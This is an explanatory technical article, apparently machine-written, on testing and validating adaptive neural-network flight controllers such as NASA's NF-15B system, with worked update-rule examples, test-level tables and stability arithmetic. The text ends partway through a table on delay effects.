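# Validating adaptive neural networks in safety-critical avionics

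## How an adaptive network works in a flight control system, and the levels at which it is tested

Avionics are the electronic systems of an aircraft, and engineers call them safety-critical if their failure could kill people or destroy the aircraft. One example is the flight control computer. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, this computer links the pilot's stick to the control surfaces (the movable parts of the wings and tail that turn the aircraft) in place of rods or cables. Many times a second, it reads the stick and the motion sensors, calculates a deflection for each surface and sends the command. Since the 1990s, researchers have added neural networks to experimental controllers of this kind (Emami, Castaldi and Banazadeh, 2022, *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems*). Some of these networks keep changing their own numerical settings during the flight.

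Engineers usually first test an adaptive network as software running with a simulated aircraft. Passing this test shows that the software works with that simulation, but not that a real aircraft will fly well with the network engaged, using real computers and actuators and with a pilot at the controls. Much of the detailed public evidence comes from the Intelligent Flight Control System programme, in which NASA and Boeing flew a heavily modified F-15 fighter, the NF-15B, between 1999 and 2009.

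### Why an aircraft might need a controller that changes

A conventional flight controller multiplies the error, which is the difference between the aircraft's desired and measured motion, by fixed numbers called gains. Gains that are too high make the system over-correct and oscillate, and gains that are too low make it sluggish. The right values depend on how strongly the aircraft responds to its control surfaces, which varies with speed and altitude. The usual remedy is gain scheduling, in which engineers work out sets of gains beforehand for a number of flight conditions, and the computer selects a set, or interpolates between sets, for the current condition. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues note in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that many aerospace systems have used gain scheduling successfully, and that it sometimes works better than a learning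 system.

A gain schedule covers only the conditions that engineers foresaw. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes an aircraft that departed from controlled flight in 1984, after its wing-sweep angle changed without the matching transfer of fuel. The control system could not handle the resulting change in stability. A jammed control surface is another example. The NF-15B's two stabilators, the all-moving halves of its horizontal tail, supply most of its pitch and roll control. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, reports that with one stabilator stuck, a pitch command produces half the expected pitching moment and a significant roll that the pilot did not ask for. The main argument for a controller that adjusts itself is that engineers cannot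 prepare gains for every surface, every jam angle and every kind of damage.

Adaptation and scheduling can also work together. Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, describe a controller that estimates the behaviour of a Cessna Citation II jet while flying it. The controller learns without a neural network, but it poses the same testing problem. In simulation, its accuracy still varied with airspeed. They reduced this variation by scheduling one of the controller's tuning parameters with dynamic pressure, the pressure due to the oncoming air.

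### Fixed networks, adaptive networks, and two kinds of checking

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds the products and often passes the sums through a nonlinear function. In a fixed network, training sets the weights before operation, and they don't change afterward. An adaptive network has an update rule that keeps changing the weights during operation, a process also called online learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the same distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI.

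An ordinary feedforward network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, so a tester can compute the expected answer and compare. Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002), in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, gave this as the reason fixed networks are easier to check, and their NASA guide deals mostly with those. An adaptive network's output depends on both the present input and the weights left by all the earlier inputs. Jacklin and colleagues point out that adaptive software still behaves deterministically if it starts from the same initial conditions and receives the same inputs. Testing it is difficult because there are so many possible input histories, and the weights at the moment a control surface jams depend on the flying that came before.

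Engineers divide checking into verification and validation. Mackall and colleagues use the standard definitions of verification as building the product right and validation as building the right product. For an adaptive network, verification establishes that the code computes the update rule exactly as designed, and validation establishes that an aircraft using the rule flies acceptably, including after a failure. A network that passes verification can still fail validation, because the code may correctly implement an unsuitable rule. Konatala and colleagues relied mainly on desktop simulation for verification and on hardware tests and flight for validation.

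### Direct and indirect adaptation

An adaptive controller can use what it has learned in two ways. Emami and colleagues start from a general equation for the aircraft's motion:

x′ = f(x) + g(x)·u

Here x is the state of the aircraft (its speeds, angles and rotation rates), x′ is the rate at which the state changes, and u is the control command. The function f gives the motion that would occur without control, and g gives the effect of the controls. In indirect adaptation, the network estimates f and g, and the controller uses these estimates to calculate the command. In direct adaptation, the network supplies the command, or a correction to it, without first building a model of the aircraft. According to Emami and colleagues, the update rules can have the same mathematical structure in both cases. With direct adaptation, however, engineers can examine only the network's weights and commands,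 while with indirect adaptation they can also compare the estimates of f and g with other data.

NASA tried both approaches on the NF-15B. In the first generation, flown in 1999, fixed networks estimated the aircraft's aerodynamic coefficients. Flights in 2003 added online corrections to the estimates, but the controller did not use them, so Emami and colleagues do not count the scheme as truly adaptive. The second generation, which was direct, flew from 2006, and an improved version followed in 2008, according to Bosworth (2009), in *Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control Project Full Scale Flight Validation*; the aircraft made its last flight on 30 January 2009. Newer designs mix the two approaches. *Nonlinear adaptive longitudinal controller and flight qualities validation for a business aircraft* describes a controller for the Cessna Citation X business jet that combines online estimates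 of the aircraft's parameters with an adaptive network that corrects the remaining error.

### Once round the NF-15B control loop

Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues set out the equations of the second-generation controller in 2006, the year the flights began. Pitch, the nose-up and nose-down motion, is the simplest axis to follow.

The pilot moves the stick. A reference model, which is a short formula for the response of an aircraft with good handling, converts the stick position into a desired pitch rate, q_ref, and a desired pitch acceleration, q_ref′. The designers chose its frequency and damping to give the best grade of handling in the military flying-qualities standard. The sensors supply the actual pitch rate, q, and the tracking error is q_err = q_ref − q. Error feedback then adds a correction to the desired acceleration:

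U = q_ref′ + Kp·q_err + Ki·∫q_err dt

The fixed gain Kp acts on the present error and the fixed gain Ki on the error accumulated so far. A version described by Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, has a third term for the error's rate of change. The controller next subtracts the output of the neural network, U_ad, to get the acceleration it will command:

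commanded acceleration = U − U_ad

The next step, dynamic inversion, calculates the surface deflection that would produce this acceleration in a simplified model of the aircraft. Suppose the model gives pitch acceleration as a + b·d, where a is the acceleration due to the aircraft's current motion, d is the stabilator deflection and b is the acceleration that each degree of deflection adds. The required deflection is then d = (commanded acceleration − a)/b. Actuators move the stabilators, the aircraft responds, and sensors measure the new motion for use in the next cycle. The main feedback signals are pitch rate, roll rate, lateral acceleration and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

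As long as the onboard model's b is about right, the aircraft follows the reference model closely and the error stays small. If one stabilator jams, the true b falls by half, but the onboard model's b stays the same. From steady flight, the aircraft then delivers about half the commanded acceleration. An error builds up, the fixed gains make up some of the shortfall, and the network is meant to supply the rest.

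Roll works in much the same way, while yaw has a classical controller with no reference model. Each axis has its own network, with six inputs for roll, seven for pitch and ten for yaw. The type is called sigma-pi, after the Greek letters for sum and product, because in its full form it multiplies inputs together before weighting and adding them. NASA left out the cross-multiplication to keep down the number of weights. What remains in pitch is a sum of seven products:

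U_ad = W1·B1 + W2·B2 + … + W7·B7

The seven inputs B are the forward command, the proportional error, the integral of the error, one signal each from the roll and yaw axes, a constant, and the angle of attack. Bosworth explains that changing the weights on the command and error inputs is mathematically equivalent to changing the gains of the fixed controller. The weight on angle of attack adds a feedback path that the fixed controller lacked. The network is very small, and an engineer can say what each weight does.

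The hardware layout also matters for testing. The aircraft's own flight control system had four redundant channels, but the adaptation software ran on a separate research computer with no backup. Larson and colleagues write that this decision simplified the system and added risk. Commands between the two were delayed by four to five computing frames of 0.0125 s each, or about 0.05 to 0.06 s, according to Burken and colleagues' comparison of the flight tests.

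### The update rule, and one step of it

The weights change according to this rule:

W′ = −G(U_err·B + L·|U_err|·W)

- W is one weight, and W′ is its rate of change per second.
- G is the adaptation gain, which sets how fast the weight changes for a given error.
- U_err is the error signal, formed by multiplying the tracking error and its integral by gains and adding the results. (Larson and colleagues write Z for it.)
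- B is the input that the weight multiplies. Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues pass the inputs through a curve that keeps them between −1 and 1.
- L is the error-modification term, a damping factor that restrains the growth of the weight.
- |U_err| is the size of the error signal without its sign.

The computer applies the rule once every 0.0125 s, 80 times a second, and each time adds W′ × 0.0125 to the weight.

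To illustrate one step with invented numbers, let G = 0.5, L = 0.2, U_err = 4, B = 0.6 and W = −0.1. The first term in the bracket is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, and the second is 0.2 × 4 × (−0.1) = −0.08. Their sum is 2.32, and multiplying by −0.5 gives W′ = −1.16 per second. Over 0.0125 s the weight changes by −0.0145, from −0.1 to −0.1145, and this input's contribution to U_ad moves from −0.06 to about −0.069. Because the controller subtracts U_ad, a more negative output increases the commanded acceleration, which is correct when the aircraft is pitching more slowly than the reference model.

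Each step is tiny, but if the error and the input stayed at these values for one second, 80 steps would carry the weight to about −1.06. The damping term grows with the weight, so the weight would eventually stop falling at W = −B/L, here −3, where the two terms cancel. The bars around U_err keep the damping term from changing sign with the error. Without them, it would push the weight away from zero half the time. G affects only how quickly the weight reaches its final value. A high G speeds up adaptation after a failure, when time is short, but Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues warn that too high a value makes the weights spike and even change sign before they settle.

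NASA also restrained the rule with hard limits on the size of the weights and a dead zone, a band of small errors that the rule treats as zero. The dead zone was meant to keep the network from continually adapting to an undamaged aircraft. To choose its width, the engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in the simulator with no failure and set the threshold at 120 percent of the errors they observed. Inside the dead zone both terms of the rule are zero, so each weight keeps its last value. The network stops adapting but still adds its output to the command.

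### The test levels

An adaptive network goes through several levels of test between the equations and a flight, each replacing some simulated part with a real one. Organisations name and divide these levels differently. *The Aircraft Simulation Role in Improving Flight Safety Through Control Room Training* (Shy, Hageman and Le, 2002) lists four simulation set-ups at NASA's Dryden centre, the home of the NF-15B: all-software, pilot-in-the-loop, hardware-in-the-loop and aircraft-in-the-loop. Konatala and colleagues use separate model-in-the-loop and software-in-the-loop stages, both of which would count as all-software at Dryden. The table gives a common scheme.

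| Level | Control software | Computer | Aircraft | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop linear model | Design equations | Desktop | Linear equations for one flight condition | None, or scripted inputs |
| Nonlinear simulation | Design model | Desktop | Full simulated motion, actuators and sensors | Scripted inputs |
| Software-in-the-loop | Real code | Desktop | As above | Scripted or recorded inputs |
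| Hardware-in-the-loop | Real code | Real flight computer | Simulated in real time | Scripted inputs, or a real pilot in a simulator cockpit |
| Aircraft-in-the-loop | Real code | Real, installed in the aircraft | Real aircraft on the ground, simulated flight | Scripted inputs or a real pilot |
| Flight | Real code | Real | Real, usually with an artificial failure | Real |

A linear model is accurate only for small movements around one speed and altitude, but engineers can apply classical methods to it to calculate how high the gains of a fixed controller may go before the aircraft becomes unstable. The nonlinear simulation covers large movements in all six degrees of freedom (three directions of travel and three of rotation), using tables of aerodynamic data and models of the engines, actuators and sensors. Its builders decide how closely it represents the real aircraft. Konatala and colleagues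 had a simple actuator model, which assumed that the surfaces reach the commanded position, and a detailed one that included the air load on the hinge and the dynamics of the control cables. At Dryden, such a simulation ran on a single workstation and did not have to run in real time, so it suited Monte Carlo analysis, in which engineers make many runs with randomly varied conditions.

Software-in-the-loop testing runs the controller's actual code. On both the NF-15B and the Citation, the engineers designed the controller as a block diagram in Simulink and generated C code from it. Larson and colleagues describe testing this translation with a check case, a set of inputs and the outputs the developer expects. The team ran it first in Simulink, then on the C code in a workstation, and then on the research computer connected to a simulation. This replay test can confirm that the code matches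 the design, but its inputs come from a file, so the network's output cannot alter them. Finding out whether the aircraft settles down or oscillates requires a closed-loop test, in which the network's output moves the simulated aircraft and so changes the next input.

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the software moves to the flight computer, and the simulation has to run in real time and exchange signals with the computer as the aircraft would. In the NF-15B check case, the results could never match exactly because 64-bit signals had to be reduced to 16 bits to travel on the aircraft's data bus. Engineers also use this level to insert faults and to test new hardware before installing it in the aircraft. A pilot can take part at this level or earlier. Dryden's simulators had an electrically driven stick, a projected view of the terrain and a fixed cockpit, so the pilot could see a sudden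 lurch but not feel it.

In an aircraft-in-the-loop test, the simulation connects to the complete aircraft on the ground. The wiring and installed computers are real, and the control surfaces may move, but without aerodynamic load. A parked aircraft does not pitch or roll, so the simulation has to supply the motion signals. Konatala and colleagues ran more limited ground tests. They removed the simulated aircraft, connected the controller to the real sensors and servo motors, and sent dummy commands to confirm that the connections worked. Both procedures can be called ground testing, but only the first closes the control loop through a simulated aircraft in flight.

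In flight tests, usually only the failure is artificial. The NF-15B team imitated a jam by commanding one stabilator to hold a fixed position. To imitate damage that makes an aircraft less stable, they changed how the canards, two small surfaces ahead of the wing, responded to angle of attack. Konatala and colleagues suggest a milder substitute, lowering the flaps or landing gear, which changes the aerodynamics enough to give the controller something to adapt to.

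## Specifying and running the software-in-the-loop test

Engineers can judge whether a test run passed only if they have written down beforehand what the software must do. Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet (2010), in *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, tested a research model of NASA's direct adaptive controller without its original requirements, so they had to choose their own failure limits. One was a change in sideslip (the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from the side) of more than 5 degrees within one time step of 0.005 s, or 1,000 degrees per second. Limits this loose catch gross faults, but an aircraft that merely handled badly would pass.

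### Requirements for a component that changes

Mackall and colleagues want the requirements for any neural network to state its type, its learning algorithm, its inputs and outputs, and the acceptable errors. Their guide includes a sample specification for a fixed network that NASA flew on the F-15. The largest error in any output had to stay within 15 percent and the average error within 5 percent, and the network had to run about 40 times a second. It also gave the range of every input and the treatment of values outside that range. For example, a Mach number below 0.2 became 0.2 before it reached the network. Engineers have to compare these ranges with the places where the aircraft will fly. Mackall and colleagues warn that a restriction on altitude can be dangerous if the aircraft has to operate in Death Valley, which lies below sea level.

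An error limit of this kind requires a known right answer. For the fixed network, that answer came from existing aerodynamic data. An adaptive network has no such reference, because the right output depends on a failure that has not happened yet. Mackall and colleagues acknowledge that their guide does not comprehensively cover networks that learn in operation. The guide adds a few items for these networks: a range of error percentages, a maximum number of learning cycles, a time limit for learning, and a test of the time to adapt. It lists repeatability among the measurements for all networks.

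The table gives sample requirements for these items and for the starting weights and weight limits. Their wording and figures are invented for illustration.

| Item | Sample requirement |
|---|---|
| Inputs and ranges | The software shall hold any network input outside −1 to 1 at the nearer limit and record the event. |
| Starting weights | All weights shall be zero when the pilot first engages the network, and again after any restart in flight. |
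| Weight limits | No weight shall go outside −5 to 5. |
| Time to adapt | After a stabilator jam, the pitch-rate error shall fall below 1 degree per second within 5 s and stay there during the next three pitch commands. |
| Allowed error | The pitch-rate error shall not exceed 6 degrees per second at any time after the jam. |
| Repeatability | Two runs on the same computer, with the same starting weights and inputs, shall give identical weights at every step. |

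The starting weights need a requirement because a learning algorithm can settle at different values depending on where it begins. Always using the same starting values does not fully solve this because, as Jacklin and colleagues point out, the controller may have to start in flight, after a computer reboot or when the pilot switches it on, and the aircraft may already be damaged by then.

A time limit also needs a definition of "adapted". Mackall and colleagues list several signs that a network can stop learning: the error has fallen below a set value, a set number of iterations has passed, or progress has stalled. Of these, only the error is a safe guide in flight. A weight may stop changing because the error is inside the dead zone, and Jacklin and colleagues note that learning can stop once control is good enough, long before the learned values are correct. It is therefore better to define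 the time to adapt by the aircraft's response than by the weights. Jacklin and colleagues consider that a learning system flying an aircraft must produce useful results in as little as a few seconds.

The allowed error should differ between phases of the flight. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues propose separate criteria for the disturbance while the failure happens and the network adapts, for handling afterwards, and for unwanted motion in other axes, such as roll after a pitch command. Their simulations of the F-15 controller support this separation. They imitated damage by multiplying the canard response by factors between −0.5 and 2. The network clearly reduced the initial pitch disturbance when the factor was negative. With positive factors, the disturbance was smaller and the network did not reduce it. The network made no visible difference to the pilot's later pitch commands in either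 case. An average error over the whole run would have mixed these results together.

Engineers can also quantify handling by fitting a short formula to the simulated response. For the undamaged aircraft, Gupta and colleagues obtained a damping of 1.1 and a time delay of 0.005 s. For a damaged aircraft with a fully trained network, the damping was 0.63 and the delay 0.026 s, and the formula fitted less well. A requirement can set limits on these values if it also limits the mismatch between the formula and the full simulation.

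### The check case and its tolerance

Any difference between repeated runs on the same computer is a fault, but engineers need a tolerance when they compare runs on different computers. The check case that Larson and colleagues describe shows at which stage the differences between computers arise.

In Simulink, a mismatch with the developer's expected outputs suggests a wrong model version or a different software set-up. On the workstation, which runs the generated C code, a mismatch suggests an error in translating the model to C. On the research computer, hand-written C code passes aircraft data into the network and commands out of it, while a PC simulates the aircraft's data buses. If the results agree on the workstation but not on the research computer, the likely causes are the compiler, the hand-written code or the bus connection.

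Results in the last stage can't agree exactly because the bus reduces numbers from 64 bits to 16, but engineers can estimate the effect. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values. If the bus has to carry roll rates from −300 to 300 degrees per second, those values are about 0.009 degrees per second apart, so rounding to the nearest one gives an error of up to about 0.005 degrees per second.

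In a fixed network, this rounding affects only the current output, but in an adaptive network it also enters the update rule and has a lasting effect on the weights. Mackall and colleagues warn that rounding errors can grow from one iteration to the next and, in the worst case, make an algorithm diverge. The damping term in the NF-15B rule counteracts this growth. With the invented values from the worked step above (G = 0.5, L = 0.2, U_err = 4), it reduces a difference between two versions of a weight at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.4 per second, or by about a third each second. Inside the dead zone, however, the difference remains. Rounding can also put the error just inside the dead zone in one version and just outside it in the other, so that only one of them adapts. The largest mismatches are therefore likely near such thresholds.

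Larson and colleagues accepted results within "an acceptable tolerance" but did not give a figure or a method for setting it. One reasonable method is to add the 16-bit rounding to the desktop version and run the check case with and without it. The difference between the two runs is the error in each signal that the bus alone can explain, and the tolerance should be slightly larger. To check that the tolerance is not too loose, the engineers can deliberately change one gain by a few percent and confirm that the comparison fails. The comparison should include the network's weights as well as its output, because errors in two weights can cancel in the output.

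Because the expected outputs come from the design model, a faulty design will pass all three stages.

### "Shall" statements, discrepancy reports and regression tests

The NF-15B team wrote a plan for the formal tests as a set of numbered, absolute requirements, known as "shall" statements. Larson and colleagues describe a procedure for each requirement, with a simulation script that supplied the inputs and a file that recorded the outputs. The scripts made the tests faster and more repeatable. The test conductor and a witness both judged whether each test passed, and the record included the requirement's number.

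The tests covered the bus messages, the configuration files, the paths through the code, the networks with and without simulated failures, and the jolt when a network disengages. In one comparison, a script moved the stick and pedals first one way and then the other in all three axes. The engineers ran it once with the all-software version and once with the research computer connected, and compared the aircraft's motion, surface positions and network commands over time.

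Each failed test led to a discrepancy report, which the team classed as a required fix, a minor limitation or a problem that a change of procedure could avoid. Testing then continued to the end of the plan, so that one fault did not hide others. The team corrected some discrepancies with a new configuration file, then ran regression tests, repeating selected tests to check that the correction had not broken anything else. Fixing others would have required a new software build, and the team judged these minor and recorded them without fixing them.

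Correcting a fault through a configuration file avoids a new build, but it can alter what an adaptive network learns as much as a code change can. On the NF-15B, these files held the gains, the dead zones and the upper and lower weight limits, and a new value for any of them can have this effect. The regression tests should therefore include full runs with simulated failures, as well as the test that prompted the correction.

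With current computers, engineers can often rerun every simulation after a change. Weiser (2025), in *Verification and Clearance of a Flight Control System*, describes the tests for HAP-ALPHA, an uncrewed solar aircraft of the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Its controller does not learn, but the procedure would suit one that does. The full set of simulations, with automatic scoring, takes about two hours on a 16-core computer, so the team can run it after every significant change.

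### Replay or closed loop

In a replay test, the script supplies both the sensor signals and the pilot's commands, so any difference between two runs must come from the component itself. Engineers can repeat the run exactly and inspect each step. Replay tests suit check cases, timing measurements, reconstructing an event from recorded flight data, and regression testing after a change that should not affect behaviour, such as a new compiler.

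Checking the limits on error and adaptation time requires a closed-loop test, because a recorded error does not shrink when the network makes the right correction. In this test, the script supplies only the pilot's commands.

Recorded flights can also be used for this. Larson and colleagues drove the simulation with the stick, pedal and throttle movements from a flight at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, in which a simulated stabilator jam began 7.5 s into the manoeuvre. The simulated angle of attack, bank angle and rotation rates closely matched the flight. The yaw network's output did not, although the signal was very small. Such a test closes the loop through the aircraft but not through the pilot, because the recorded stick movements stay the same even if the simulated aircraft starts to roll the other way. To test a handling requirement, engineers need a mathematical model of the pilot or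 a real pilot in a simulator.

It helps to name the kind of test in each requirement. Replay tests can cover the input ranges and repeatability in the table above, while the time to adapt and the allowed error need closed-loop tests. The weight limits need both, because a replay with extreme inputs shows whether the software enforces the limits, and closed-loop runs show whether the network can still compensate for a failure within those limits.

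### Choosing the test cases

A test case specifies the flight condition, the failure, the pilot's commands, the disturbances and, for an adaptive network, the starting weights. The simplest way to choose cases is a grid, in which engineers select a few values of each quantity and run the combinations. Weiser used a grid for the first round of tests on HAP-ALPHA. The disturbance tests in that round covered three altitudes and four speeds, with gusts of three lengths from four directions. A grid is easy to understand, and engineers can easily see where each failed case falls in it.

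A grid of test points works best when the aircraft's behaviour between two neighbouring points lies between the results at those points, which is roughly true of a linear system. According to *Towards Validation of an Adaptive Flight Control Simulation Using Statistical Emulation*, a NASA paper, empirical testing is enough for simple systems that behave almost linearly and rely on people to handle unusual flight conditions. An adaptive network that helps to fly a damaged aircraft is not such a system.

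The number of combinations also grows quickly. The three networks of the NF-15B have 23 weights in total. Testing only a low and a high starting value for each weight would take 2²³ runs, or about 8.4 million, for one flight condition and one failure.

Engineers can reduce the number of runs by covering every combination of a few parameters at a time. Thompson and colleagues varied eight gains of the fixed controller and three learning gains, and divided the range of each into five parts. Testing every combination of parts would have taken 5¹¹ runs, about 49 million. They generated a set that included every combination of parts for any three parameters at least once, and chose values at random within each part. This took 487 runs of 10 s each. The method will find a fault that depends on two or three parameters, as long as the five divisions are fine enough, but it may miss one that depends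 on four.

Slightly over half of the 487 runs failed. Some outputs had become "not a number", a marker that computers return for an undefined calculation. The same cases produced no such failures when the neural networks were removed. A program that looks for patterns in test results found that fewer than 10 percent of runs succeeded when one gain in the roll controller was between 0.54 and 0.60 (its normal value is 0.5). Runs also failed throughout the rest of the gain's range, so changing the gain would not have solved the problem.

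The researchers then recorded the roll network's inputs and found a moment when the network received ordinary numbers but output "not a number". They gave these inputs to a model checker, a program that systematically explores the states software can reach. The model checker had run out of memory on the whole simulation, but it could handle the roll network's code alone. It traced the fault to an exponential function that received a value without any check on its size. Limiting the value removed the failures.

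The model dated from 2001 and was a research tool, not the software that flew. The fault still illustrates a weakness of the check case. It appeared in both the Simulink model and the C code generated from it, so comparing the two would not have revealed it.

### Searching for the worst case

With grid or random sampling, most runs pass. A search uses earlier results to choose the next case, so it needs a score for how close each run came to failure, as well as a pass or fail result. Jacklin and colleagues describe two such search tools, the first of which was still under development in 2005.

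The Automated Neural Flight Controller Test (ANCT) runs Simulink models. The engineer enters the lowest and highest values of each input, the step size and the failure criteria. ANCT can run all the input combinations, pick random ones or use a genetic algorithm, which keeps the cases closest to failure and combines and alters them to produce new ones. It stores the cases and results in a database.

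Robustness Analysis for Control Law Evaluation (RASCLE) connects to an existing nonlinear simulation and searches for unstable regions in as few runs as possible. It repeatedly estimates which direction of parameter change reduces stability fastest and moves the parameters that way. This kind of search can stop at a local worst case and miss a more serious one elsewhere. Genetic algorithms explore more widely but usually need more runs, and neither method guarantees that the worst case has been found.

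The pilot's commands can be part of the search. Menon, Bates and Postlethwaite (2005) searched simultaneously for the worst stick inputs and the worst combination of uncertain aircraft parameters, and found that it was important to include the uncertainty. They did not study adaptive networks, but their approach is relevant because the pilot's earlier commands help determine an adaptive network's weights.

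The tests of HAP-ALPHA allow a direct comparison of searching and random sampling. After the grid tests, Weiser used a genetic algorithm and a local search to vary the altitude, speed, gust and centre of gravity, along with six aerodynamic properties that could each differ by up to 15 percent from the model. The search found violations of three of the six limits examined. The vertical load factor, for example, reached 2.39 g against a limit of 2 g. Weiser then ran four sets of 3,000 random simulations, one with the normal aircraft model and one with each of the three worst sets of aircraft parameters, varying the flight condition and the gust. None of the 12,000 runs was worse than the cases the search had found. Random sampling alone would have understated the extremes, but it showed how rare they were.

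*A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes open-source software that runs automated stress tests on adaptive controllers for small four-rotor drones. It includes two conventional and five adaptive controllers, and simulates wind, payloads, weakened rotors and delays. The software runs a batch of randomised flights, then repeats the batch with stronger disturbances until the success rate falls to a chosen value, such as 10 percent, or the disturbance reaches a set maximum. A flight fails if the drone strays more than 5 metres from its intended position.

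This method measures the margin before failure, which a test at one fixed level does not. In one example, as the payload increased in steps to twice the drone's mass, a conventional controller's performance deteriorated considerably, while two adaptive controllers kept high success rates. In another, gusts of up to 5 metres per second increased the tracking error but caused no failures in 100 flights at each level, so the test showed only that the limit was above 5 metres per second. The suite can also lengthen the delay between command and response until control fails. One conventional controller tolerated a delay of 0.06 s on a circular course but became unstable at 0.07 s. Zhang and colleagues caution that this limit depends on the controller, the course and the error threshold.

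### What code coverage measures

Software engineers use code coverage to judge whether they have tested enough. The basic measure is the share of instructions that the tests execute. Decision coverage requires the tests to make each decision in the code come out true at least once and false at least once. The strictest common measure, modified condition/decision coverage, applies to decisions with several parts, such as "the network is engaged and the error is outside the dead zone". The tests must show that each part can change the outcome on its own.

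These measures help testers find missing tests. Weiser added many of the failure and wind tests because the coverage reports showed that normal flights never reached certain parts of the code, such as the handling of airspeeds outside the permitted range. The final set achieved 100 percent on all three measures, but 4 to 5 percent of the tests still failed. Some were false alarms, in which the aircraft's protection software intervened as planned and the scoring program counted this as poor tracking. In many others, a gust pushed the aircraft past its limits before full deflection of the control surfaces could bring it back.

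Coverage is even less informative for an adaptive network, because most of what the network does depends on numbers rather than decisions in the code. The pitch output of the NF-15B network is a sum of seven products, and the computer executes the same instructions whatever the weights are. The update rule has only a few decisions, which handle the dead zone and the weight limits. A single run that starts inside the dead zone and later drives the weights to both limits could cover them all, but it would leave almost every other combination of weights untested. In the model that Thompson and colleagues examined, any run that used the roll network executed the faulty exponential function, but the fault appeared only when the value was too large.

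It is more useful to record which weights, errors and flight conditions have occurred together in the tests. Large gaps in this record show where the network's behaviour is unknown. There is no agreed percentage of coverage that is enough, because the importance of a gap depends on whether the aircraft could encounter that combination in service.

### What a series of passes can show

If every run passes, the number of runs sets an upper limit on the failure rate. Let p be the probability that a random run fails. The probability that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent limit is the value of p for which this falls to 5 percent:

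(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 passes, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. With 3,000 passes, the limit is 1 in 1,000, which is why Weiser chose sets of 3,000 runs. The formula applies only if no run fails. With one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. If the engineers correct the fault, the count should start again from zero because the software has changed.

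For large passenger aircraft, the usual target is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If each run represented one hour of ordinary flight, engineers would need three billion runs without a failure, or about 340,000 years of simulated flight. A thousand computers, each simulating a thousand times faster than real time, would take about four months. Weiser could accept a far higher risk per hour because the first HAP-ALPHA is an uncrewed aircraft that will fly for less than 100 hours.

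Engineers can reduce the number of test hours by testing rare events separately. Suppose a control surface jams once in 100,000 flight hours. To keep the combined risk of a jam and a network failure below one in a billion per hour, the network can fail to handle at most one jam in 10,000. Showing this takes 30,000 simulated jams without a failure, which is practical on a desktop simulation. This argument depends on a reliable figure for the jam rate, and it leaves out the risk that the network disturbs an undamaged aircraft. If the network is engaged throughout every flight, that risk is present in every hour, and engineers again need billions of test hours.

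The runs must also be independent random samples of the conditions in service. A 10 s run contains 800 weight updates at the NF-15B's rate, but it counts as one trial because each update depends on the one before. Grid points and cases from a worst-case search do not count as trials because they are chosen deliberately. A thousand runs with random gusts but the same starting weights and stick movements provide little evidence about other weights and movements. More runs also cannot correct an error in the simulated aircraft. If the simulation leaves out a delay or overstates the power of a control surface, the same error affects all three billion hours.

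## Why a component that passes can still fail in the whole system

A pass can be misleading if the simulated aircraft is inaccurate. A replay test can also mislead, even if every number in it is correct, because it leaves out the surrounding system, which affects how an adaptive network behaves.

### From the output back to the weights

In the NF-15B's control loop, the network's output changes the aircraft's motion, which changes the tracking error the network receives a moment later. The same would be true of a fixed network in its place.

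In an adaptive network, the error also changes the weights, which changes the response to every later input. A correction that is too late or too strong therefore disturbs the aircraft twice, once directly and again through what the network learns from the result.

The code determines only part of this sequence. Suppose engineers load identical software into two aircraft, one of which has slower actuators. The same stick movements will produce different motion, different errors and therefore different network weights in each aircraft. One may settle while the other oscillates, and comparing their software would not explain why, because whether a disturbance dies away or grows depends on the whole loop. A microphone and a loudspeaker can likewise each work perfectly and still produce feedback when they are in the same room with the volume turned up.

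### One weight, with and without a delay

A model with a single weight is enough to show the effect. Let w be the weight and w* the value at which the aircraft would respond correctly. To keep the mathematics simple, let the tracking error be the difference between them:

e = w − w*

The update rule moves the weight against the error:

w′ = −a·e

The number a sets the speed of adaptation. It combines the adaptation gain with the strength of the aircraft's response. Let a be 5 per second, w* be 1 and the starting weight be 2, so the error starts at 1.

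In a replay test with a constant recorded error of 1, the weight falls by 5 every second. After 10 seconds it has gone from 2 to −48. Although the code is correct, the weight will keep falling for as long as the recording lasts because the recorded error never shrinks.

In a closed loop, the error shrinks as the weight approaches w*. The error follows e(t) = e(0)·exp(−a·t), so it falls to 5 percent of its starting value after 0.6 s, and the weight settles at 1.

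Real loops also contain delays, from computers, data buses, sensors and actuators. If the update rule receives each error T seconds late, it becomes:

w′(t) = −a·e(t − T)

To find the longest delay the loop can tolerate, look for the case in which the error oscillates without growing or shrinking, e = sin(ωt). Since w* is constant, e′ equals w′, and therefore:

ω·cos(ωt) = −a·sin(ωt − ωT)

The two sides match if ωT = π/2 and ω = a, which gives a·T = π/2, or about 1.57. The loop is stable only if a·T is smaller than this. With a = 5 per second, the delay must be less than about 0.31 s. At the limit, the correction is a quarter of a cycle late, so when the error reaches zero, the rule is still responding to the previous peak and pushes the weight past the target at full speed.

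The table shows the closed-loop result for several delays. It assumes that the error had been constant at 1 until the network engaged.

| Delay T | a·T | Error in the closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | Falls smoothly to zero |
| 0.1 s | 0.5 | Overshoots to about −0.04, then settles |
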